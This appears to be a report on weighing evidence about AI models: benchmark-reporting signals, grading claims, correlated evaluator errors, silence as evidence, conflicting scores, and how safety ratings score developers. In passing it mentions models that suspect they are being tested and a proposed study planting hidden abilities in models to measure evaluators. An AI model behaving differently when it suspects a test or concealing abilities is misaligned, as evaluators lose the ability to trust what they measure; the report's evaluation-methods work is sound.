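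Editors also keep a public list of sources they have argued about repeatedly, so that they don't have to repeat the same arguments. Each label, such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated", applies to a publication as a whole, and a generally reliable newspaper can still print a company's announcement almost unchanged. Under the rules, editors should not count such an article as independent, but they can follow this rule only if they recognise that the article is a reprinted announcement.

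These rules govern what an encyclopedia can print, and they exclude much first-hand evidence by design. Meemi's forum post about FrontierMath would have been a poor source for Wikipedia, since anyone can post under a pseudonym, but Tamay Besiroglu confirmed the story in a reply to the post. A Wikipedia editor could sensibly have waited for a news outlet to report it, but someone assessing o3's score that week would have done better to read the reply.

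### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, the database of published benchmark results, applies some of the same ideas to AI. Each score has four signals, and the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives exact rules for calculating them. A computer can apply these rules to a whole collection, which avoids some of the disagreement between human graders, but the signals still depend on what people entered in the database.

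*Reproducibility* concerns whether an outsider has the information needed to run the test again. The rule covers eight items, not all of which apply to every test:

| Item | Tests it applies to |
|---|---|
| Name of the testing software | All |
| Version of the testing software | All |
| Which test questions, or how many | All |
| Settings for generating answers, such as temperature | Those where the model writes an answer |
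| Limit on the length of the output | Those where the model writes an answer |
| Reasoning budget | Those known to involve reasoning |
| How the set-up handles long interactions | Those known to use an agent |
| Number of attempts | Those known to use an agent |

A result gets a warning if even one applicable item is missing. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results in the current collection have such a gap, most often the output limit (77%) or the settings for generating answers (76%). Reuel and colleagues put the share at 96.5% in June, but the fall isn't good evidence that reporting has improved, because the collection has grown and the rule has changed. The earlier rule accepted only two specific settings for most tests, while the new one lists more items and allows several ways to satisfy each.

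Under the new rule, if a record doesn't show whether the model used reasoning or an agent set-up, the check skips the items for those tests. A developer that omits this basic fact can therefore get fewer warnings than one that discloses it but leaves out the budget.

*Completeness* is the share of 28 fields describing a benchmark, such as its goals, scoring and limitations, that have been filled in. Most fields score 0 or 1, and a field with several parts scores the fraction of parts filled in. If 14 fields are full, four are half full and the rest are empty, the benchmark scores 16 out of 28, or 57%. The score is given to the benchmark rather than to each test run on it, so a careful test and a careless one on the same benchmark get the same score.

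Scores in the current collection range from 7% to 93%. Reuel and colleagues found that two of the 28 fields were always full and two were always empty, so no benchmark could score below 2 out of 28 or above 26. Of the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with an automatically generated description scored 93% and the others scored 11%. Much of the difference in scores therefore reflects whether software has written a description of the benchmark.

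*Provenance* records whether a result came from the developer, a third party or both working together. It also lists the risks linked to the benchmark, though these don't affect any score. Of 134,652 unique combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 8% are reported by the developer and 92% by third parties.

That is a surprisingly small share for developers, since they ran most of the evaluations cited in system cards. The main reason is probably that the database takes many of its results from public leaderboards and from testing software that outsiders run on hundreds of models. One project, aiXamine, accounts for 311 of the benchmarks listed. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that outsiders produced most of the evidence about any particular model. In an example from the EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers, 31% of a flagship model's results came from its developer.

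The third-party label depends on how the contributor described the relationship, and the signal has no field for payment, editing rights or ownership of the questions. An Epoch AI test of o3 on FrontierMath would presumably count as third-party, even though OpenAI owned most of the problems.

*Comparability* concerns whether results that should agree do. The system gives a warning when the gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeds 5% of the scale's range. It checks for gaps between different set-ups and between different reporting parties. Gaps exceeded the threshold in 475 of 2,761 eligible groups with different set-ups (17%), and in 21% of groups with different parties.

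A uniform threshold is easy to apply but does not account for chance. On a 30-question test, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points and trigger a warning. A rise from 95% to 99% on a test with thousands of questions does not trigger one, even though the model makes only a fifth as many mistakes.

The written formula for parties also has a gap. It groups results by the tester's relationship to the developer, so two outside testers would count as one party, and a disagreement between them would trigger no warning. Yet Reuel and colleagues give such a disagreement as an example: Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may not have tested the same model. Matching names is difficult. When the researchers checked a sample of the database's matches by hand, 98.3% were correct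 for models but only 77.4% for benchmarks.

The EvalEval Coalition is right to insist that none of the signals is a grade, since a badly designed test can have flawless documentation. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The principles in the Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* also rule out filling gaps with estimates or silently merging developers' results with outsiders'. But according to the Coalition's *Quickstart*, the default summary page shows the median of all the reported results for a model on a benchmark. A reader has to open the detailed view to see which scores went into the median.

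### Grades for four types of claim

A grading system for AI has to cover more than benchmark scores, and the best source depends on the claim. The table below is this report's own illustration, not an established standard. It uses GRADE's four levels, from high to very low, and like the Admiralty code, it allows a claim to be rated higher or lower than its source.

A claim starts with a high rating if it comes from the strongest kind of source for that type of claim, a moderate rating if it comes from another source with first-hand evidence, and a low rating if its source is only passing it on. Each serious reason to lower or raise the rating then moves it one level.

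| Type of claim | Strongest kind of source | What lowers the grade | What raises the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | An outside tester that ran the test itself | Missing settings, or an unexplained difference from another tester's score | A separate run by someone else with a similar result |
| The absence of a dangerous capability | An outside specialist with deep access and enough time for strong elicitation | A small sample, performance still rising when the budget ran out, or signs that the model suspected a test | A randomised comparison with people who lacked the model, or a failed attempt to train the capability back in |
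| An internal practice | An auditor or embedded evaluator who has seen the original records | Redactions that affect the conclusion, or a policy that has changed since | Agreement between the records and staff who spoke privately, or an admission against the company's interest |
| An incident | An outside investigator with the original logs | Unnamed witnesses, or an account from someone selling a remedy | Confirmation by the party with most to lose |

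Access matters most for the second row, and readers can use the AI Assurance Levels to judge access. The three marks proposed for auditors, which cover control, shared components and evidence, are more useful for judging an internal practice.

Developers' benchmark scores start at moderate because outsiders can check them and usually get results within several points. Developers' claims that a danger is absent also start at moderate, but the grade will often fall because weak tests are so common there, so this starting level is less generous than it may look. A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, so it would start at low as evidence that the company does it.

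### Two claims graded

Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. A claim that GPT-5 scores 98.9% would start with a high rating because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, but the 14-point gap between sources would lower the rating to moderate.

The grade probably drops again for missing settings, since 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results in the database lacked the temperature or the output limit. Reuel and colleagues also quote an Artificial Analysis score of 99.4% on the same benchmark, perhaps for a different reasoning setting. The exact figure therefore gets a low grade, and readers shouldn't use it to rank GPT-5 above a rival with 97%.

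The weaker claim that GPT-5 solves more than four-fifths of the problems deserves a high grade on the same evidence, because even the lowest score supports it and the missing settings hardly matter. It is still a claim about a score on public problems, some of which may have been in the training data.

The second claim, which a reader might have taken from OpenAI's 2024 study, is that GPT-4 gives people no significant help in creating biological weapons. OpenAI developed GPT-4 and had first-hand evidence, so the claim starts at moderate. The study randomly assigned people to work with or without GPT-4, a strong design for this question, which raises the grade to high.

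The claim's grade then falls twice, to low. It falls first because the study had only 100 participants, split between experts and students and again between those with and without the model, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It falls again because OpenAI tested each stage of the task separately, the choice Chan criticised, which made an effect harder to detect. The low grade means that the study gave little support to the claim that GPT-4 was no help, not that GPT-4 was dangerous.

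Someone else could reasonably lower the grade only once, to moderate, since the small sample partly explains why no single stage reached significance. As with GRADE, the written reasons let a critic dispute one step without starting again.

### Status and method

The main objection to any fixed ranking of sources is that it rewards status over method. The same biological study would have started one level higher if an outside specialist with good access had run it. A respected institute's hurried test may get too much credit, and an unknown researcher's better test too little. The effect can also reinforce itself, because a group that isn't yet on the list of good sources will find it harder to get the access and funding it needs to earn a place there.

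Grading the claim separately from its source partly solves this problem. When Meemi first reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, an analyst using the Admiralty code would have graded the source F and the claim perhaps 3. After Besiroglu confirmed it, the claim could have gone up to 1 while Meemi stayed at F. A single ranking with system cards near the top and forum posts near the bottom could not have recorded that an unknown contractor was right.

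It also helps to define the strongest source by the work it did. In the table, an outside specialist that lacked enough time or access doesn't start at high on a dangerous capability, whatever its reputation. Likewise, OpenAI's study got a higher level than a developer's study otherwise would, because it was randomised.

The objection still has force because older studies found that people let their opinion of the source affect their mark for the information. In the larger experiments, the mark for the information also mattered more when the source was reliable, so a well-supported claim from a poor source gained less from its support. A rater could reduce this effect by having one person grade the test's method from a copy with the names removed and another grade the source. That would work for a benchmark run, but an account of a company's internal practices usually reveals who wrote it.

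Some claims also leave little to grade except the source. If a company says its staff never use an unreleased model without monitoring, and no outsider has seen the records, the reader has no method to assess and little to go on beyond the company's track record of accurate statements. A new company has no track record, so its claim would get an F and a 6 in the Admiralty code, and the reader should wait for better evidence.

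## Combining sources that depend on one another

Several moderately good sources can add up to strong evidence for a claim, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. If two evaluators run the same flawed test, they will probably get the same wrong answer, even if they have no ties to each other or to the developer.

### Likelihood ratios

Evidence supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%.

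Suppose the claim is that a new model lacks a dangerous capability, and a reader initially thinks this is as likely as not. The figures here are invented. If the model lacks the capability, its developer reports "below threshold" with probability 0.95. If the model has it, the developer may miss it through weak testing, and still reports "below threshold" with probability 0.60. An outside evaluator is more accurate overall, with corresponding probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30.

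| Evidence | Probability if the model lacks the capability | Probability if the model has it | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports "below threshold" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Evaluator agrees | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 83% |
| Five news stories repeat the developer | Same either way | Same either way | 1 | 83% |
| The five stories, wrongly counted as five new reports | 0.95 each | 0.60 each | 1.58 each | 98% |

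The news stories add no evidence that the announcement is true, because journalists would have covered it either way. Treating this circular reporting as confirmation would cut the reader's remaining doubt from about one in six to one in fifty.

The result also depends on the starting probability, so readers who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the model. With the same two reports, a reader who began at 20% would end at 54%, and one who began at 90% would end at 98%.

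A report of "above threshold" would change the reader's estimate much more. On these figures, a developer makes that report with probability 0.05 if the model lacks the capability and 0.40 if it has it. That report alone would lower the reader's probability that the model lacks the capability from 50% to 11%, whereas the reassuring report raised it only to 61%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to miss a capability when the developer has missed it too. Suppose the evaluator misses 30% of capabilities overall but 45% of those the developer missed. The evaluator's ratio then falls from 3 to 2, and the reader should arrive at 76% instead of 83%. This could happen even if the developer had no influence on the evaluator, perhaps because both find the same things hard to test.

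### The effective number of sources

The correlation between sources' errors, written *ρ*, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. For *n* equally good sources, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging *n* unrelated measurements divides the variance of the error by *n*, but a correlation of *ρ* between measurements multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. The effective number of sources is the number of unrelated sources whose average would be equally precise. Six sources with a correlation of 0.8 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2.

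| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 6 sources | 20 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the errors of different sources have a correlation of *ρ*, the sources together count for at most 1/*ρ* independent ones, however many there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that when auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors counts for more than two independent opinions. It is usually better to look for one source that works differently than for ten more of the same kind.

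A reader can get a rough combined likelihood ratio by raising the ratio of one source to the power of the effective number of sources. Six independent reports with a ratio of 1.58 each would raise a probability of 50% to 94%. If the reports depend on one another and count as only 1.2, they would raise it to 63%.

The formula assumes that every pair of sources is equally correlated, which is rarely true. Five stories based on one announcement are almost perfectly correlated with each other, but perhaps only weakly with an evaluator's report. A reader should therefore group the sources that share an origin, count each group once, and then consider how much the groups depend on one another.

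### Shared causes of error

Sources that use the same test set share its faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Everyone who ran the old version used the same faulty problems, so agreement between testers couldn't have revealed the errors.

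Evaluations can also depend on one another when evaluators have the same limited access. If a developer gives three evaluators a week each with a version that refuses dangerous requests, all three may miss what a longer test without refusals would have found. Developers also copy scores from one another, so one mistaken score can appear in many documents that look separate. A third-party evaluation might catch the mistake, but only eight of the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined included one.

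Extra testers can't make up for a weakness they all share. Suppose there is a probability *γ* that a flaw in the common method makes every tester miss a problem, and that otherwise each tester misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *k* testers miss it is *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*^*k*, which never falls below *γ*. If *γ* is 20% and *q* is 30%, one tester misses the problem 44% of the time, three all miss it 22% of the time, and ten all miss it 20% of the time.

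Many evaluators now use AI models to mark other models' answers, and these judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of short texts. The models had to decide whether one text followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

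The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but unrelated mistakes would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, far from the near-certainty a reader might expect from nine matching votes.

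The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and people often disagree about questions like these, so 0.39 may not apply to newer models or to safety tests. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the judges had to choose the better of two answers. An evaluation that reports agreement among several AI judges should therefore also report how often they agree with people.

### Separate teams that fail together

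Sources that share no tools can still make the same errors, because different people can find the same things difficult. The classic evidence comes from software engineering, where some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. They assumed that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

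Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the 126 or so we would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

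About half of the faults found occurred in two or more programs. All of these shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they weren't the result of students at one university learning the same bad habits. Several came from gaps in the programmers' understanding. For instance, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

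Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small program they used. They concluded only that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy.

The comparison with AI evaluation is loose, but evaluators' errors should also be correlated. The students had a clear specification and 15 sets of sample data with expected outputs for debugging their programs. Evaluators looking for deception or sabotage have neither, and many of them have read the same papers and learned the same methods, so their errors could easily be more correlated than the students' were.

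### What a missing result implies

Silence can be evidence too. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Sellers know buyers will reason this way, so they disclose the true number.

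*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains how the same reasoning applies to a group of companies. The company with the best result publishes it, so the company with the second-best must publish too or look worse than it is, and so on. Economists call this *unravelling*. If this held for AI safety results, readers should treat a missing result as a bad one.

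The argument needs several conditions, and AI reporting often fails to meet them:

- *The company has the result, and readers know it.* Often nobody outside the company knows whether it ran the test.
- *Publishing costs nothing.* A detailed result on weapons or cyberattacks could help attackers or competitors, so a company may withhold good results as well as bad ones.
- *Readers can check what the company publishes.* If they can't, a company with a bad result can publish a falsely reassuring one instead of staying silent.
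- *Everyone agrees on what counts as good.* A high score for finding software flaws could attract security customers and alarm regulators, so silence may be the safest choice whatever the score.
- *Readers are suspicious enough.* In a laboratory experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many of those receiving it weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

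A likelihood ratio can express how much silence matters. Suppose a developer would publish a good result 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.70, or one seventh, and lowers the probability of a good result from 50% to about 13%. For a developer that rarely publishes anything, with figures of 20% and 10%, silence lowers the probability only to about 47%. These figures are also invented, but they show that the significance of silence can vary greatly between developers.

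A missing score is most suspicious when the test is cheap to run, competitors publish their results, and the company published its own for earlier models. When a company stops reporting a benchmark, it is worth asking the company why, although the benchmark may simply have become too easy. Real cases are rarely clear. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, Mistral had the lowest score and was the only developer that hadn't published its own. That is consistent with companies withholding poor scores, but the Mistral model dated from 2024 and was older than most of the others, so it would probably have come last anyway.

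Redacting a document withholds less than saying nothing. Anthropic had a commercial reason to redact METR's November assessment whether or not the removed material was embarrassing, so readers shouldn't assume the worst about it, but they should be less confident than if they had seen it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that every fact left out is no better than the worst one presented. Similarly, if a company runs 40 benchmark tests and chooses ten scores for its launch post, those ten are probably a poor guide to the other 30, even if every score is accurate.

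### What to do when findings conflict

Conflicts are visible only where at least two parties have tested the same thing. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test models on longer tasks with tools, but for only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. A developer's score on an agentic benchmark may therefore look undisputed only because nobody else has checked it.

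When two findings do conflict, it is tempting to ask who is lying. There are usually several duller explanations to check before that:

1. *Version.* Check that both parties tested the same release of the model and the same problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the rest, its score on the full set would be 67%.
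2. *Settings.* Compare the reasoning level, output limit, computing resources and hosting company. Epoch AI found that one host didn't receive the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS through the intermediary Epoch used, so the low, medium and high levels all performed the same. Anthropic found that a strict memory limit on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench could end a task that would otherwise have succeeded, while the official leaderboard used a more lenient set-up.
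3. *Elicitation.* Compare the prompts, tools, scaffold and number of attempts. For a dangerous capability, a well-documented success usually outweighs a failure to find one.
4. *Date.* Find out when each test took place, and whether anyone has since changed the model, the safeguards or the marking. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch adjusted several models' scores after finding faults in two problems. Someone comparing an old score with a new one might have thought the models had improved.
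5. *Chance.* Work out whether the gap is larger than the number of questions or runs could explain. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

If the results still differ, the best next step is for one party to repeat the test with the other's exact set-up. If the gap then disappears, the set-up caused it. The developer's honesty is in question if it described its set-up falsely, hid failed runs or refuses to explain a result that nobody can reproduce. Missing settings alone are weak evidence of dishonesty because they are very common.

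In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%. That gap is too large for chance on a benchmark with a few hundred problems, but these checks reveal differences in testing that could explain it without OpenAI having inflated its score. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had prompted the model to use a Python tool, whereas Epoch had used its own scaffold. Epoch's notes on the benchmark also mention that different tests used different sets of problems, 180 in an earlier set and 290 in a later one.

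Given these differences, a reader needn't assume dishonesty, though they don't prove that OpenAI's score was right. A reader also shouldn't average the two scores, because the result, 21.5%, would describe neither set-up. It is better to report that o3-mini solved 11% with Epoch's scaffold and 32% in OpenAI's test with a Python tool, and to use the score whose set-up is closer to the intended use.

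### Where the numbers would come from

The probabilities in the worked example would ideally come from track records. To estimate how often a developer reports "below threshold" when its model has a dangerous capability, someone would need many past reports and a reliable way to find out later which were wrong. Epoch's GPQA comparison is a small track record for benchmark scores. Nothing similar exists for dangerous capabilities, partly because a capability that everyone missed may never be discovered.

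Researchers could test evaluators directly by training a hidden ability into some models and not others, giving all the models to several evaluators, and recording which models each evaluator reported as having the ability. This would show how often each evaluator reports the ability when it is present and how often when it is absent. The cases that several evaluators missed would show how strongly their errors are correlated. The test would not show whether evaluators do equally well at finding abilities that nobody deliberately trained.

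Very rare failures are even harder to assess. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at that level. A claim that several AI safeguards would all fail together only once in a million uses has the same weakness, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes the failures are independent, which nobody has been able to measure.

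Without track records, the inputs are guesses, and a precise result gives a false impression of how much anyone knows. Suppose the developer's 0.60 in the worked example could range from 0.40 to 0.90, and the evaluator's 0.30 from 0.15 to 0.60. The reader's 83% could then be anywhere from 61% to 93%, even before allowing for correlated errors or a different starting point. An assessor who publishes such a figure should include the range and the assumptions. The calculation is still useful for finding which assumption matters most and for catching gross errors, such as counting one announcement six times.

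Even experts who try to be cautious can get an input badly wrong. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the benchmark's problems and assumed, as a conservative figure, that 10% had errors. The later update found more than four times as many errors as assumed. Epoch AI now rescales scores from the old version so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, using an error rate of 43% for the three easier tiers. This turns a raw score of 40% on those tiers into 70%, whereas the assumed 10% error rate would have given only 44%.

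## How citations affect ratings of models and companies

A rating lets people use evidence without reading it, so a mistaken citation can influence decisions by people who never see it. A business choosing between two AI suppliers may notice which has the higher score but is unlikely to check which policy sentence made the difference.

### From documents to a published grade

To build a rating, raters choose indicators, which are separate questions such as whether a company lets outsiders repeat its tests. They collect evidence on each indicator, usually from documents, and score the indicator under a written rule. They then weight each indicator, combine the scores and publish the result as a number or a letter.

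*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) rated the safety frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Each developer got a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each of 65 indicators. Anthropic had the highest total at 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI sorts its indicators into groups, weights each one within its group, and then weights the groups within larger groups. The effect of one indicator on the total is therefore

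change in total = change in score × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ

where the *w*s are the weights of the indicator and of every group above it. A single indicator several levels down usually has little effect, but a rater who reads every vague promise generously can raise a total a lot.

### Three ratings and what they measure

SaferAI's rating measures what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The researchers ignored system cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish far more of these than small ones. A company scores 0% for anything its framework doesn't mention, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers checked whether a framework described a process but didn't judge the quality of that process, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold it had set far too high.

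Companies can also break their promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Four researchers took part in the scoring and review. The published description of their work includes no stage at which companies could reply, though the researchers did rescore companies that updated their frameworks during the assessment.

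Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Accountability Lab's scores for training-data summaries both measure disclosure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the index and publishes the evidence for each company's score. CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, lists a question for each indicator, any evidence the raters found, a score of 0 or 1, and the reason for the score. It also includes an example of an answer that would earn the point, which makes the scoring rule easier to apply.

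xAI earned one point on the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and energy. A company that discloses nothing on an indicator scores 0, but it can sometimes earn the point by saying it doesn't know. For example, Stanford CRFM gives the point for data workers' pay and conditions to a developer that discloses it doesn't know about them. That is reasonable in a transparency index, but the point isn't evidence that the workers are well treated.

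An all-or-nothing score also hides partial disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its data, although the report quotes a system card that mentions public information, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. xAI disclosed nothing on this point and also got 0. The quoted line doesn't say whether OpenAI used other models to generate data, one of the methods the indicator covers, so a 0 is defensible. But a reader who saw only the two scores would think the companies had disclosed equally little.

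The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) mixes several kinds of evidence. Its third edition, from December, rates eight companies with the help of a panel of AI researchers and governance specialists. According to Stelling and colleagues, the index has 33 indicators in six areas. Companies can supply evidence through a 34-question survey. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about internal use of models, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

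The survey can reveal facts that a rater who read only frameworks would miss. In the July edition's *Survey Responses* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Like a system card, OpenAI's answer is still a developer's account of its own conduct.

| | SaferAI's framework scores | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
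|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Safety frameworks only | Company documents and web pages | Company documents, a survey and expert judgement |
| Company's reply | No stage for one in the published process | None shown in xAI's first 26 entries | Answers to the survey |
| Missing information | 0% | 0 | 0% on some indicators, though a survey answer may fill the gap |
| What it mainly measures | Promises | Disclosure | Promises, disclosure and reported practice |

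These differences can reverse the order of two companies. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Two ratings that consider much more than frameworks, from AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch gave it 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's scores are useful for comparing what companies have promised, but they are a poor guide to which company is safer.

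Giving companies a zero on topics they don't address keeps them from protecting their ratings by publishing less. The zero is accurate as a score for disclosure or written promises, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the company does nothing. Similarly, a blank in Evaluation Cards doesn't mean that a model failed a test. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework.

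Ratings can also depend on one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, a set of scores from July 2025, uses much the same indicators as SaferAI's rating, with the same weights where they overlap. If a company scores low on both for failing to look for unknown risks, the second score adds little independent evidence.

The July scores still differ from SaferAI's later ones. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in July to 23% in SaferAI's paper, while xAI's rose from 5% to 22%. xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version in August 2025, which could explain much of its rise. Meta's fall could reflect a change in its framework or in the raters' judgement, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

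### OpenAI's score for replication by third parties

One of SaferAI's indicators asks whether outsiders repeat a developer's evaluations or carry them out in its place. It belongs to a group about how a developer monitors its models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's scores in that group were:

| Indicator | Weight in the group | OpenAI's score | Points added to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation strong enough to match an attacker's | 30% | 90% | 27.0 |
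| Frequency of evaluations | 25% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Allowance for later improvements to a model | 15% | 25% | 3.75 |
| Outside vetting of test methods | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Replication by third parties | 15% | 25% | 3.75 |
| Whole group | 100% | | 36.0 |

Raising the score for replication from 25% to 75% would add 50 × 0.15, or 7.5 points, to the group's score, taking it from 36% to 43.5%. The group has a weight of 40% in a larger group, which counts for half of risk treatment, which counts for a quarter of the total. OpenAI's total would therefore rise by 7.5 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25, or about 0.4 points. The published figure would become 34%, the same as Anthropic's, because OpenAI's total before rounding is about 33.4%.

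The 25% is based on two passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. On page 13, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on independent evaluations, but only "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" and "when available and feasible". On page 8, it says a more intensive investigation may include third-party assessments, at the request of an internal committee. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outside evaluation was optional and that OpenAI had not committed to having its tests replicated.

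Suppose a rater had copied only the end of the sentence on page 13, "OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". It looks like a firm promise, and 75% would be a plausible score for it. A reader who searched the document for those words would find them, and would discover the mistake only by reading the whole sentence.

A rater who missed both passages would presumably have given 0%. The group score would then fall by 3.75 points, but the published total would stay at 33%.

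The same misreading would matter more in the rating for security measures, where SaferAI uses the higher of two scores, one for the company's own measures and one for an outside check. OpenAI has 40% for its own measures and 25% for the outside check, so the second score currently has no effect. If a rater raised the outside-check score to 75% because of this misreading, OpenAI's security score would rise from 40% to 75% and its total by about 1.5 points. Its published total would then be 35%, ahead of Anthropic's.

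OpenAI's framework provides for third-party auditors to check its security controls regularly, a provision that careful readers could disagree about. SaferAI gave it only 25% because it doesn't cover models at OpenAI's highest risk level and because the audits appear to check measures already in place, while the indicator requires proof in advance that the measures will be enough.

Raters' judgement can affect scores as much as a misread quotation. Stelling and colleagues describe OpenAI's commitment to outside vetting of its capability tests as discretionary and score it at 10%. They describe its commitment to outside vetting of its safeguard tests in almost the same words but score it at 50%. Some of the gap is probably because they count the firm promise of security audits only in the second case. If the second score were also 10%, its group would lose 12 points, more than the 7.5 points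 at stake in the replication example.

None of these scores measures how much outside testing OpenAI arranges. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it coordinated outside assessments of deception, laboratory planning, offensive cybersecurity and other risks, and gave assessors early versions of the model and some versions with fewer safeguards. It says this work supplements the tests under its Preparedness Framework. A supplementary test may be valuable without replicating anything, so even a rating that counted actual practice might not have given OpenAI full marks for replication.

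### An error in the sums

Because SaferAI published every score and weight, readers can check its arithmetic as well as its quotations. One group of three indicators, with published weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, covers assurance processes, which are meant to provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI scored 25%, 50% and 10% on these indicators, which should give 32%, but its published group score is 30%. Anthropic's group score should be 16% but is listed as 14%, and Google DeepMind's should be 24% but is listed as 22%.

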